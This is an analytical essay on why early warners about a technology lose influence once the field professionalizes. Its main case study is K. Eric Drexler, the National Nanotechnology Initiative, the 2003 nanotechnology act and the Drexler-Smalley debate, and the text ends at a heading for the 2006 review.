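# Why early technology alarmists are sidelined once their field professionalizes

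## What counts as an alarmist and as being sidelined

Some of the first people to warn the public about a technology had little say in the institutions that later formed around it. In the 1980s, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" for a proposal to build objects with molecule-sized machines, and he wrote about its dangers as well as its promise. The US government later set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) to fund research at that scale. The NNI backed chemistry and materials science, and Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, judged that it largely excluded Drexler.

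Whether his case belongs to a pattern is an open question, partly because "alarmist" and "sidelined" can mean almost anything. Here, an early alarmist is someone who publicly warned of a technology's dangers before any institution existed to deal with them. The word usually implies exaggeration, but here it does not, so it applies whether the warnings came true, did not come true, or concern a danger that is still in dispute.

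The timing condition excludes many people who might seem to qualify. In 1994 French beekeepers began to report that honeybees were not returning to their hives, and the evidence came to implicate Gaucho, an insecticide that Bayer sold for coating seeds. The 2013 volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of histories of hazards and the responses to them, includes the case. The beekeepers raised an alarm, but they don't meet the condition because France already had a system for assessing and authorizing pesticides. Early alarmists give their warnings before such an institution exists, and when one is built, someone has to decide who joins it.

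Harassment is distinct from being sidelined. Carl Cranor, in another chapter of the European Environment Agency volume, noted that scientists in many of its cases were harassed for bringing unwelcome news. Harassed scientists often lose influence too, but either can happen without the other. A scientist can keep a laboratory and a committee seat through years of abuse, or be dismissed from policy work with a courteous letter of thanks.

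### Professionalization and boundary work

Professionalization is the process by which a loose group of concerned people becomes a field with paid posts, credentials, funders and official bodies. Sociologists have long argued over how strictly to use the word. Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, objected that people applied it to any occupation with increasing specialization, licensing or job security. He thought autonomous expertise and an ideal of service, two older marks of a profession, mattered more. The loose sense is more useful for tracing when a field acquired posts and grants, but the strict sense is closer to what makes trouble for early alarmists, because a group with autonomous expertise also claims to decide who is competent to judge.

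In bioethics the change took little more than a decade. By Muehlhauser's account, theologians and philosophers began to work on the ethics of new medical techniques during the 1960s, largely because doctors preferred not to. Charitable foundations then paid for research centres, including the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Muehlhauser calls his summary a gross oversimplification, but it shows clearly enough that professionalization does not always work against outsiders, since here the outsiders became the profession and doctors lost authority to them.

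Temperament may matter too. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) looked back on his paper and listed three orientations that people bring to professional work: "discipline-professional", "careerist" and "missionary". Early alarmists sound most like missionaries, and a field with salaries and promotions presumably has more room for the other two. But Wilensky expected the average professional to mix professional and nonprofessional orientations, so it would be too simple to say that careerists replace missionaries.

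Boundary work is the effort by scientists to mark some people or claims as outside science, often to protect authority or resources. The idea comes from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who pointed out in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) that scientists and administrators draw this line every day, as when the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics. They do so even though philosophers had tried for generations to agree on what separates science from everything else, without success. Gieryn found that they credit science with whichever qualities distinguish it from the rival at hand. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, campaigning for public support of research, described science as empirical and useful when contrasting it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when contrasting it with engineering.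 Tyndall's interests guided which qualities he mentioned, but Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith, since science has all of them.

Gieryn identified three goals of boundary work. Scientists may want to extend their authority into territory that another occupation claims. They may want a monopoly, so they label rivals within the field as outsiders, with terms such as "pseudo" or "amateur". Or they may want to protect their autonomy by blaming people outside science for bad consequences. Every profession pursues these goals as it forms, so Gieryn was not surprised to find the same style of argument among physicians and artists. An early alarmist can get in the way of all three goals, most obviously the last. Researchers who fear regulation have a reason to keep their distance from a colleague who talks about catastrophe.

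His example of monopoly comes from Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century. Phrenologists held that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain, and that the shape of the skull reveals the size of each organ. The public regarded George Combe, their loudest champion in Scotland, as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. The city's anatomists and their allies replied that he had religious and political ambitions, that his theory was too vague to test, and that he appealed to the public because the experts had rejected him. The anatomists' side won, and Combe did not get the chair of Logic at the university. The Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely gave phrenology a hearing, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let Combe form a section for it.

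Combe was not an alarmist, and he was also wrong. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The anatomists had a good case against him, but they were also defending their reputations and a division of university labour. Sound objections and professional interests are mixed in this way whenever scientists exclude somebody. *Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004) describes nanotechnology researchers using the label "science fiction" to set the boundaries of their field, and readers can't judge from the label alone whether the claims it was applied to were sound.

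### Seat, money and agenda

Being sidelined means losing, or never getting, membership of the decision-making body, research funding, or the power to decide which questions count.

A person can lose one of these and keep another. Combe had no university chair and the learned societies would not hear him, but he still lobbied successfully for rehabilitation programmes in prisons, arguing that prisoners needed training for work that suited their innate capacities. Physiologists meanwhile absorbed some of the ideas of Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, but did not accept Combe as a colleague. Combe's influence therefore can't be judged from the membership lists of Edinburgh's scientific bodies alone.

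Funding can also vary independently of the other two. Advocates of cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, had bitter relations with cryobiologists, who study life at low temperatures. According to one cryonicist's history, which Muehlhauser retells with a warning about bias, the cryobiologists' professional society changed its bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining. Private donors kept cryonics going anyway. Someone who gets no public grant may still have a patron, so a case based on funding needs to specify the source.

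Sociologists who study protest use a related distinction. In a 1975 book on 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, William Gamson separated two kinds of success, according to a review of the field, *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994). One was acceptance, which meant that a group's opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. The other was new advantages, which meant that the people the group spoke for gained something. Combining the two gives four possible outcomes.

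| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response | Co-optation |
| Not accepted | Preemption | Collapse |

Acceptance corresponds roughly to having a seat, and new advantages to getting one's way on the agenda. Preemption fits an early alarmist who stays outside while their worry becomes official policy. In co-optation, an institution takes critics in and wins their support while changing little of what it does. An alarmist who cares more about the danger than about a position should prefer preemption, even though co-optation looks more successful when judged by committee membership. Giugni notes that Gamson himself made little use of the four-way scheme and mostly analysed acceptance and advantages separately.

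### Four questions and five explanations

That an early alarmist is missing from an institution does not establish that anyone kept them out, or that the alarm was the reason. Four questions help to narrow it down:

1. Did the person seek a role?
2. Did an identifiable actor refuse it?
3. Did comparable people who had raised no alarm fare better?
4. Did the institution take up the person's concern anyway?

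Many people who warn about a technology never want to run anything. They return to the laboratory, write another book or retire, and their absence from a committee ten years later needs no special explanation. If they did want a role, the next step is to look for a refusal by an identifiable person or institution, such as a funding agency that rejected a proposal or an official who removed someone from a list. A documented refusal is strong evidence of sidelining, while the lack of one is weaker evidence against it, especially when the question is whether someone's concerns were kept off the agenda, because a committee that considers only uncontroversial questions never has to reject the others in writing.

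The comparison with people who raised no alarm is the hardest to make and probably the most informative. Most scientists never sit on a national committee, whatever they have said in public. To show that a warning kept someone off, historians would want to find colleagues of similar standing in the same field who kept quiet and were appointed, but they seldom look for such people.

Researchers can disagree about causes even with a good-sized sample, as they did over Gamson's 53 groups. Gamson concluded that a group's own organization and tactics did much to determine whether it succeeded. Giugni reports that Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data, found that organization and tactics had no effect, and pointed to national crises instead; other reanalyses came closer to Gamson's conclusion. A handful of individual careers will not settle causes more firmly, but they can make one explanation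 more plausible than another in a particular case.

An institution may take up a concern without adopting what the campaigners asked for. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of the Townsend Movement, which campaigned from 1934 for a payment of $200 a month to Americans aged sixty or older, funded by a sales tax. Congress never adopted the plan, so the movement failed by its own standard, but it influenced the passage of the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave financial assistance to the elderly. It is hard to tell how much of the Act to credit to the campaign, since public opinion or a general crisis can push a government the same way at the same time. Similarly, when an early alarmist's concern turns up in an official programme, the institution may have listened to the alarmist or may have reached the concern by another route.

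There are five rival explanations for why some early alarmists are sidelined, though they can overlap, as good arguments and professional interests did in Edinburgh. The answers to the four questions support some explanations more than others. For instance, a refusal by someone competing for the same grants supports the first explanation below, while the fourth seems more plausible if quiet colleagues also lost their places.

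- Rivals for funding, or companies with something to lose, pushed the alarmists out.
- The alarmists were wrong, or they made enemies of the people whose support they needed.
- The first alarmists kept control of the new institution, and the people left outside were other critics, whom they shut out.
- Governments wanted a body of their own and replaced the informal group of experts that had come before it.
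- There is no general tendency to explain, because the pattern comes from choosing memorable cases and passing over the early alarmists who did well.

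## Pushed out by rivals for funding, as in nanotechnology

Drexler is the usual example of an early alarmist whom competitors pushed out to protect their funding and reputation. *The incredible shrinking man* (Regis, 2004), published in *Wired*, presented him as a prodigy whom big science had shoved aside. One part of the story is unusually well supported, because a lobbyist told a reporter what his organization had asked a senator's staff to do. The rest is harder to establish, and much of it depends on the order of events.

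### One proposal, with a promise and a danger

Drexler was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1970s when he began to think that people could adapt the molecular machinery of living cells to build other things. He published the idea in a journal article in 1981, and his book *Engines of Creation* brought it to the public in 1986. *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) gives a sympathetic account of both. The central device is the "assembler", a molecule-sized machine that could put atoms together in nearly any arrangement that chemistry permits. A single assembler would take impossibly long to make anything big enough to use, so assemblers would first have to copy themselves. If every machine makes one copy per round, one assembler becomes more than a billion after thirty rounds. Drexler imagined pumping such machines into a vat with fuel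 and raw materials, and taking out a finished rocket engine less than a day later.

Because replicators copy themselves, one that escaped and could feed on ordinary matter might multiply until it had consumed all life on Earth. Drexler called this the "gray goo problem" and wrote that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". He was an early alarmist, because he wrote this in 1986, before nanotechnology had any institutions.

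Drexler soon qualified the warning. By 1990 he was arguing that a replicator designed for a vat of special fluid could no more survive in the wild than a car could refuel itself from tree sap. Later, according to The New Atlantis' *Notes & Briefs*, he and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, described manufacturing systems "no more mobile than a desktop printer", hoping to turn attention to weapons, economic disruption and political abuse. Robert Freitas, a researcher who shared Drexler's vision, did the first serious calculations on gray goo. Keiper reports that Freitas found replicators could in theory destroy the biosphere in under three hours under some unlikely conditions, but that the burst of heat would reveal them. Replicators slow enough to avoid detection by their heat would need about twenty months, leaving time to organize a defence.

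Drexler argued from the beginning that nanotechnology's potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent, and he never asked anyone to stop. In 1986 he co-founded the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit meant to prepare society for advanced technologies. Its first conference, in October 1989, attracted about 150 people, according to MIT Technology Review. Ten years later the institute drafted guidelines that would forbid machines able to replicate in an uncontrolled natural environment. For a while, politicians in Washington also listened to Drexler. When he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1992, Al Gore, a few months from becoming vice-president, said he could not remember a more interesting panel, according to the newspaper Creative Loafing.

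### The founding of the NNI

Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous, but others used it for different work. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had coined it in 1974 for very precise machining, and around 1990 the journalist Simson Garfinkel found specialists claiming it for their own work. The director of a national facility at Cornell University used it to mean chip-making, and a chemist at MIT used it to mean synthetic organic chemistry. By 1992, according to Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology history*, Drexler had started to say "molecular nanotechnology" or "molecular manufacturing" to distinguish his proposal.

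The federal programme began in November 1996, when civil servants from several agencies started meeting regularly to compare their plans for nanoscale research, according to an official review, the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). The group stayed informal until September 1998, when it became an official interagency working group under the White House. It sponsored workshops, surveyed laboratories around the world, and finished the first draft of a plan in August 1999. The Clinton administration then included the plan in its fiscal year 2001 budget request and named it the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In his January 2000 State of the Union address, Clinton spoke of molecular computers the size of a teardrop.

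The NNI was already running when an Act of 2003 gave it a statutory basis. *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, a summary of the House bill by the National Institutes of Health, correctly described the bill as putting ongoing activities into statute. People sometimes date the NNI to 2003, as the National Nanomanufacturing Network did when it wrote that the Act "established the NNI". This error makes the lobbying of 2003 look like a fight over who would be let in at the start, although the agencies had by then been dividing up NNI money for three years.

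Bill Joy's essay came out in *Wired* in April 2000, while Congress was still considering the first NNI budget. Joy, a software entrepreneur, called for a halt to the research because self-replicating machines might wipe out life. The idea was fourteen years old, but Joy made it widely known when chemists and physicists had the most to lose from it. The Foresight Institute maintains that the chemist Richard Smalley, the NNI's leading scientific spokesman, declared Drexler's machines impossible because he feared for government funding, though this is one side's account of an opponent's motives in a long technical dispute. The physicist Richard Jones, who thinks Drexler drew the wrong lessons from biology, offers better support for the claim. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), he wrote that such fears gave mainstream scientists a strong stimulus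 to argue in public that Drexler's vision was impossible. Neil Munro, a Washington reporter quoted in the Foresight Institute's *National Journal covers NAS molecular manufacturing review*, likewise described a faction of nanotechnologists playing the technology down to preserve federal support.

The working group had drafted its plan for the NNI eight months before Joy's essay appeared, so the essay can explain why scientists became hostile in public after 2000 but not how the NNI was designed.

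### How a wider definition moved the money

To count what the government was spending on nanotechnology, the White House budget office defined it as research at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) that creates or uses structures with novel properties due to their small size. The definition also included work that builds such structures into larger materials. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding*, complained that the word had come to mean any technology with nanoscale features. That is a slight overstatement, because the official definition required novel properties as well as small size, but many substances behave differently when ground finely enough. One National Science Foundation official told Congress that photography was a branch of nanotechnology.

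The definition did not exclude molecular manufacturing. One of the NNI's official "Grand Challenges" was to make materials that are correct down to the single molecule, which is close to what Drexler wanted. But the definition also covered many other subjects, and those had laboratories, graduate students and results. The NNI also had no central fund that could have put a large sum into an untried idea. Each agency controlled its own money and chose projects that served its own mission. In the first year, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense and Energy accounted for $361 million of the $464 million, and they already supported chemists, physicists and materials scientists.

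| Fiscal year | Federal spending on nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| 1999 | $255 million |
| 2000 | $270 million |
| 2001, first year of the NNI | $464 million |
| 2002, estimate | $605 million |
| 2003, request | $710 million |

These are the National Research Council's figures, and part of the growth was relabelling. Some agency representatives told the council that 25 to 30 per cent of the increase in 2002, or roughly $35 million to $42 million, came from moving existing research into the NNI. Spending still kept rising, and federal agencies gave researchers almost a billion dollars in 2004, according to the historian McCray. The New Atlantis, the journal that Keiper edited, judged in 2005 that virtually all the money had gone into work far more mundane than molecular manufacturing.

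Scientists outside Drexler's circle attributed this to the lack of experimental work on his ideas. *Support for nanobots shrinking* (2003) quotes Kevin Ausman, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, saying that Drexler's robotics "isn't nanotechnology that anyone is working on experimentally". Keiper concedes that nobody knew how to make an assembler. An agency that judged proposals in the ordinary way would have preferred a chemist with a new coating to a theorist with a design for a machine that no one could build, whatever either had said about danger.

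Even so, the NNI's supporters used Drexler's imagery. The government's launch brochure was titled *Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, and in May 2003 the Congressional Research Service (2003) was still explaining nanotechnology to legislators as the control of matter "atom by atom, or molecule by molecule". Keiper quotes a Clinton White House official as saying that it takes something new and exciting to persuade the people who make budgets. Like Tyndall, the NNI's supporters changed their description to suit the audience, presenting nanotechnology as a revolution to appropriations committees and as ordinary materials science to anyone who asked about gray goo.

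### The study that Congress dropped

In February 2003 Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House Science Committee, introduced a bill to put the programme into law. At a committee hearing on 9 April, one witness's testimony, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), was about the more ambitious kind of nanotechnology. The text the committee sent to the full House, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, required the National Academy of Sciences to study molecular manufacturing within three years as part of a review. The reviewers were to describe the state of the technology, identify the main barriers, look at relevant research and seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, they were to estimate when it might reach commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19.

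The Senate's own bill would have set up two research centres where the House bill ordered studies, according to a comparison by the American Institute of Physics. Howard Lovy, a journalist who followed the legislation on his blog, noticed in the autumn that the study was missing from the Senate version. In an update to *Why won't we take that one small step?* (2003), he added that a federal spokesperson had told him of a draft dated 30 October that included a study of "molecular self-assembly". The final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), kept that wording, and President Bush signed it on 3 December.

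| | House bill, May 2003 | Law, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the feasibility study | Molecular manufacturing | Molecular self-assembly |
| Estimate of the time to commercial use | Required, if feasible | None |
| Recommended research agenda | Required, if feasible | None |
| Safety study covers self-replicating machines | Yes | Yes |
| Safety study covers the spread of molecular manufacturing | Yes | No |

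In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to place them. Chemists understood it well by 2003, and Congress had in effect asked the country's most prestigious scientific body whether a process already used in clothing was possible. Jones gives the example of self-assembling polymers, which manufacturers use in surface treatments, including the one on stain-resistant trousers.

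A trade newsletter, *TNT Weekly*, first assumed that politicians had mixed up self-assembly and assemblers. Lovy disagreed. In *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003), he argued that people who understood nanotechnology had chosen the words with care, to keep molecular manufacturing out. The newsletter came round to his view a week later, after hearing the same from people who were in a position to know, and called the outcome a farce. Its editors also noticed the oddity in the table above, that a law which refused to ask whether molecular machinery was feasible was still prepared to worry about self-replicating machines escaping into the wild. (Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* (2003) reprints the item.)

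The best evidence came in January 2004 from Nathan Tinker, executive vice-president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for nanotechnology companies that F. Mark Modzelewski had founded in 2001. Tinker told Lovy that the Alliance's leaders had complained about the House's feasibility study to the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the committee responsible for the Senate bill. They said the government should concentrate on technologies with a fairly demonstrable market in the next fifteen years or so. Tinker asked what anyone would get from a study that might cost $5 million, apart from a collection of Drexler's writings and conference papers about things nobody had done. Lovy published the conversation in a column, Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004).

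This is a documented attempt by an interested party to keep an early alarmist's question off the agenda, but the evidence doesn't prove that it changed the outcome. Lovy's column gives Tinker's account of the meeting and nothing from McCain's staff. The Senate's own bill had not contained the study, so the Alliance may only have needed to encourage senators to keep leaving it out.

The study's cost can hardly have been the reason, since $5 million is less than 0.2% of the roughly $3.7 billion the Act authorized over four years. A favourable finding would have been more awkward, because it would have brought an official research agenda competing for the same budgets. Any finding would have kept the word "nanotechnology" tied to self-replicating machines while companies were looking for investors. Tinker mentioned neither worry, so the case for a motive beyond return on investment rests on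 inference and his president's tone.

Modzelewski was openly contemptuous. When *US News* asked him why the wording had changed, he said that scientists had no interest in "futuristic sci-fi notions", echoing the "science fiction" label that López described. He said the study might in theory touch on molecular manufacturing, but added, "knowing the parties influencing the study, I doubt it". These remarks appear in Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* (molecular nanotechnology). The New Atlantis collected more of his remarks in 2004. He had called the people who blamed the Alliance "bloggers, Drexlerians, pseudo-pundits, panderers and other denizens of their mom's basements", and had ridiculed the idea of a devious cabal, although Tinker had already admitted the approach to McCain's office. In e-mails to Glenn Reynolds, a law professor on the Foresight Institute's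 board, he compared Reynolds's arguments to a drunk's belief that bugs were crawling under his skin.

Modzelewski also had access to policymakers that Drexler lacked. He testified at a U.S. Senate (2002) hearing on nanotechnology in September 2002, and Semiconductor Digest's *Nano's path to the White House paved with experts and acronyms* lists him in a technical group that advised the President's science advisers.

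Lovy reported in *National Nanotechnology 'Disarmament' Initiative* (March 2004) that an NNI official had tried and failed to withdraw Drexler's invitation to a conference at the University of South Carolina. The report is weak evidence because it rests on one unnamed source. In the same post, Drexler accused the NNI of opposing both research on molecular manufacturing and open discussion of it, and called this a path to unilateral disarmament.

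### A takeover, or many fields under one name

In Drexler's 2004 account, researchers from unrelated fields first broadened the meaning of nanotechnology so that their projects could share the glamour of the original vision, which he credits to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. The leaders of this "funding coalition" then narrowed the meaning to exclude that vision, because they feared that public worry about dangers would threaten their grants. This narrowing closely resembles what Gieryn called a bid for monopoly. It also explains why the field excluded Drexler, who had popularized its name, even though it was broad enough to include sunscreen.

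Drexler has since offered an explanation that doesn't involve a coalition. In a recent essay, he argues that complex ideas tend to "round to false" as people pass them on. He had proposed machines that would guide chemical reactions by controlling how molecules meet, much as enzymes do. The press turned this into building atom by atom, and then into tiny robots with fingers that stack atoms like toy bricks. Chemists rightly rejected the robots and believed they had rejected his proposal. Drexler was partly responsible for the confusion, since he had asked readers of his own *Scientific American* article to picture a robotic arm taking tools from a conveyor belt. The two explanations can both be true, but if many chemists sincerely rejected a caricature, fear for their grants need not have motivated as many of them.

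Jones rejects the takeover story more thoroughly. He sees nanotechnology as a "socio-political project" that political and cultural forces largely imposed on science. Semiconductor physics, colloid chemistry, materials science and several other disciplines were well established before the NNI, each with its own heroes and history, so there was no single new field to seize. These disciplines adopted the new name when governments tied funding to it, and Jones expects them to outlast it.

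He looks for the causes in the 1980s. Deregulation and the break-up of near-monopolies such as the American telephone system had shrunk the great corporate laboratories, while a 1980 American law encouraged universities to profit from patents. Scientists came under pressure to produce devices that start-ups could sell. Officials and business groups wanted a successor to biotechnology and the internet, and feared losing a race with other countries. In his view, the money would have gone to chemistry and materials science even if Drexler had never mentioned gray goo, because researchers in those fields could promise products.

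Jones credits Drexler with popularizing the word "nanotechnology" and calls it a serious mistake to write him out of the history. He thinks Drexler's trouble was his ambiguous position, because he had a doctorate from MIT but no scientific community had trained him as one of its own, and he had links to fringe movements such as cryonics. Jones warns that his observations are personal and that he took part in the debates, though Keiper, Lovy and the Foresight Institute were not detached either.

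In 2010, in comments on a post at The New Atlantis, Jones estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States. In China, Korea and Japan, he wrote, the American schism was irrelevant and researchers went where the technology led. If lobbying in Washington had been the main obstacle to molecular manufacturing, a country without that schism would have had a good chance to pull ahead. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* granted that every charge of back-room politics might be true, but did not accept that a shortage of federal money explained the absence of experiments.

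Jones's account explains the allocation of money better than Drexler's does, because it fits the timing. Agencies were funding established disciplines from the NNI's first year. Jones's account explains much less of what happened in 2003, since general pressures on science policy do not account for a trade association going to a senator's office to ask for the removal of one clause.

### The four questions applied to Drexler

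Drexler clearly wanted influence. He testified, founded an institute, and argued on the website Edge that molecular machine systems must be "a central priority" of the NNI. It is less clear whether he wanted a post or a grant. The quarrel produced no well-known case of an agency rejecting an application or someone vetoing an appointment.

The NanoBusiness Alliance opposed him, at least on the agenda. It asked for the feasibility study to be removed, and a senior member said so openly. The only evidence that rivals tried to deny him a seat comes from an unnamed source on the South Carolina conference, and that attempt failed. The agencies' ordinary habits are enough to explain the funding outcome.

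Comparing alarmists with people who raised no alarm does not support the usual story. Ideally, the comparison would be with someone who promoted molecular manufacturing but kept quiet about its dangers. The nearest is perhaps Ralph Merkle, another leader of the Foresight Institute, who by 2004 was helping at a government-funded nanotechnology centre at Georgia Tech, according to Lovy's column. His association with Drexler's ideas had not kept him out, though he is an imperfect match because the institute had also issued warnings. Vicki Colvin did raise an alarm, and she did so from a secure position inside the field, as director of a centre at Rice University that studied nanotechnology's effects on health and the environment. In April 2003 she told Congress that nanoparticles, which companies were selling, needed immediate safety tests, and she cited asbestos and DDT. So a warning was not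 enough to exclude someone. However, Colvin spoke as a chemist about existing substances, whose hazards could be tested in a laboratory.

Drexler's warning could not be separated from his technical claim in that way. Gray goo is only a danger if assemblers are possible, so anyone who wanted to calm the public could deny that they were possible, which also meant dismissing his research programme. This makes it very hard to say whether his opponents objected to the alarm or to the proposal.

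The government did take up part of Drexler's concern. The 2003 Act required a study of safeguards that had to consider self-replicating machines and their release into nature, and the NNI had set aside $17 million in its first year for the social implications of nanotechnology. In Gamson's terms, this looks like partial preemption, because the government adopted the worry but left out the person who raised it. Drexler had also asked for research into the machines, but as late as 2010, according to The New Atlantis, no federal research money had gone to the kind of nanotechnology he proposed.

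## Left out for being wrong or for making enemies

Governments and universities routinely reject weak ideas, and professional rivalry usually plays no part. Some early alarmists may lose their place because their technical claims are wrong, or because they insult people they would have needed to work with. Drexler is a good test of this explanation too, because his most eminent critic gave scientific reasons for dismissing him, and Muehlhauser has suggested that the advocates of molecular manufacturing provoked some of the hostility they met.

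### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. His objections predated the NNI. In a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he was already talking about "fat fingers and sticky fingers", and he laughingly called the people who worked on molecular nanotechnology a fan club. He made the case to a wider audience in September 2001 in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, which answered "never" to the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive.

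Suppose a robot arm a few nanometres long has to add one atom to a growing structure. An atom that is about to form a bond also interacts with the atoms around it. Smalley argued that the machine would need a separate finger for each of these neighbours, to control them all at once. The fat fingers problem is that the fingers are made of atoms too, so they can't be much thinner than the things they hold, and there isn't room for enough of them around a single reaction. The sticky fingers problem is that a tool holds an atom by bonding to it, and the bond may not break when the tool has to release the atom.

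Drexler answered in an open letter in April 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it that December with three further letters and an introduction by Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells do precise chemistry without them. An enzyme is a protein that holds molecules in the right position to react. A ribosome builds proteins by joining amino acids in the order that genetic instructions specify. Neither has to grip single atoms, because the atoms in a reacting molecule stay bonded to their neighbours. Since ribosomes exist, fingers can't always be necessary for building things precisely out of molecules.

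Drexler's denial was a little too simple. *Engines of Creation* had described assemblers that could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", a phrase that Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* still quotes. A chemist who knew only the popular book had some excuse for picturing fingers. Smalley had read the book in 1991, a year before Drexler published his full technical treatment, and told Drexler that it had led him to start working in nanotechnology.

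Smalley then conceded that a machine that used something like enzymes as tools could do precise chemistry, a concession the Foresight Institute has been keen to point out. But he objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, and that biology has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel, copper or titanium. A water-based assembler could therefore make very little of what modern industry needs. A dry one would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

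Smalley overstated the part about water. The National Research Council later pointed out that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in watery surroundings. But Smalley's request was fair, and it put the burden of proof on the person proposing the machine.

### How the exchange ended

In his second letter, Drexler turned from biology to a desktop factory that would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming replicators. Computers would direct conveyors and positioning devices to bring reactive molecules together. Because the molecules would meet only where the machine put them, most unwanted reactions would never begin. By his calculations, such a device could carry out millions of steps per second as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1. He referred Smalley to his 1992 book *Nanosystems* for the details.

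Smalley thought Drexler had changed the subject. He wrote that when a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way anyone wants, just as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. The right reaction requires many other atoms to surround and guide the molecules, and that arrangement is more or less an enzyme. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was "anything but a very, very short list".

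Only experiments could have answered that point. Smalley then overreached by taking Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed the idea could not work. Drexler could have lacked a strategy and still believed the idea was possible.

Smalley ended by describing a recent talk to about 700 school students near Houston, who had written essays on why they were "nanogeeks". Of the thirty best essays, nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to help him reassure them. Baum's introduction confirms that, besides his scientific objections, Smalley believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

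In each of his two letters, Drexler asked for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. Smalley did not reply to either request. If he was right about the chemistry, a review by the National Academies would have calmed the public with far more authority than a letter in a magazine.

The exchange came too late to explain why Congress dropped the feasibility study. It appeared on 1 December 2003, two days before President Bush signed the Act. Smalley's earlier articles could have influenced the people who drafted the Act, but that is only a guess.

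### Who could speak for the field

The New Atlantis (2004) said the letters had settled nothing and Drexler and Smalley seemed to be talking past each other. In *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, Bueno traces this to deeper disagreements about the goals, methods and theories of nanotechnology, and about what an assembler is. Drexler insisted that assemblers were mechanically feasible, while Smalley doubted that chemists could ever have enough control to build them. Bueno calls this "incommensurability", the philosophers' term for the lack of a common standard for comparing rival views.

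Bensaude-Vincent (2004), in *Two Cultures of Nanotechnology?*, adds that both camps were inspired by living systems and described them as machines, but had very different views of them. This may be why Drexler took the ribosome as encouragement to design a dry factory, while Smalley concluded from it that any such factory would have to be wet.

Still, the two men understood each other well enough to agree that the fingers were impossible, and Smalley changed his position after hearing about enzymes. Both would presumably have accepted clear experimental results, but the experiments of the time were too simple to settle the dispute. In 2000 researchers had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of one simple chemical reaction, which was far from a machine that could build complicated objects.

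Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the exchange between Drexler and Smalley as part of a political process of deciding what nanotechnology means, whose research counts and who may speak for the field. These decisions affect funding and legislation. Both men were doing boundary work, and so was the magazine. Kaplan and Radin class it among the "para-scientific" media, which are closely associated with scientific journals but also seek other audiences. In their account, these media recruited Drexler and Smalley to reduce a complex set of uncertainties to two opposed views, and the resulting controversy attracted readers and influenced research agendas.

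Their account helps explain how Smalley could gain from the exchange without proving his case. Readers who couldn't follow the chemistry could still compare a Nobel laureate who ran a laboratory with the chairman of a small nonprofit. In *clash of nanotech titans* (2003), Lovy thought Smalley sounded like a professor scolding a student, while Drexler's followers dismissed Smalley as a dinosaur who had not kept up with the research. If a scientist can scold an opponent in print and be taken seriously, he already has the authority that Smalley and Drexler were competing for.

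### The official review of 2006

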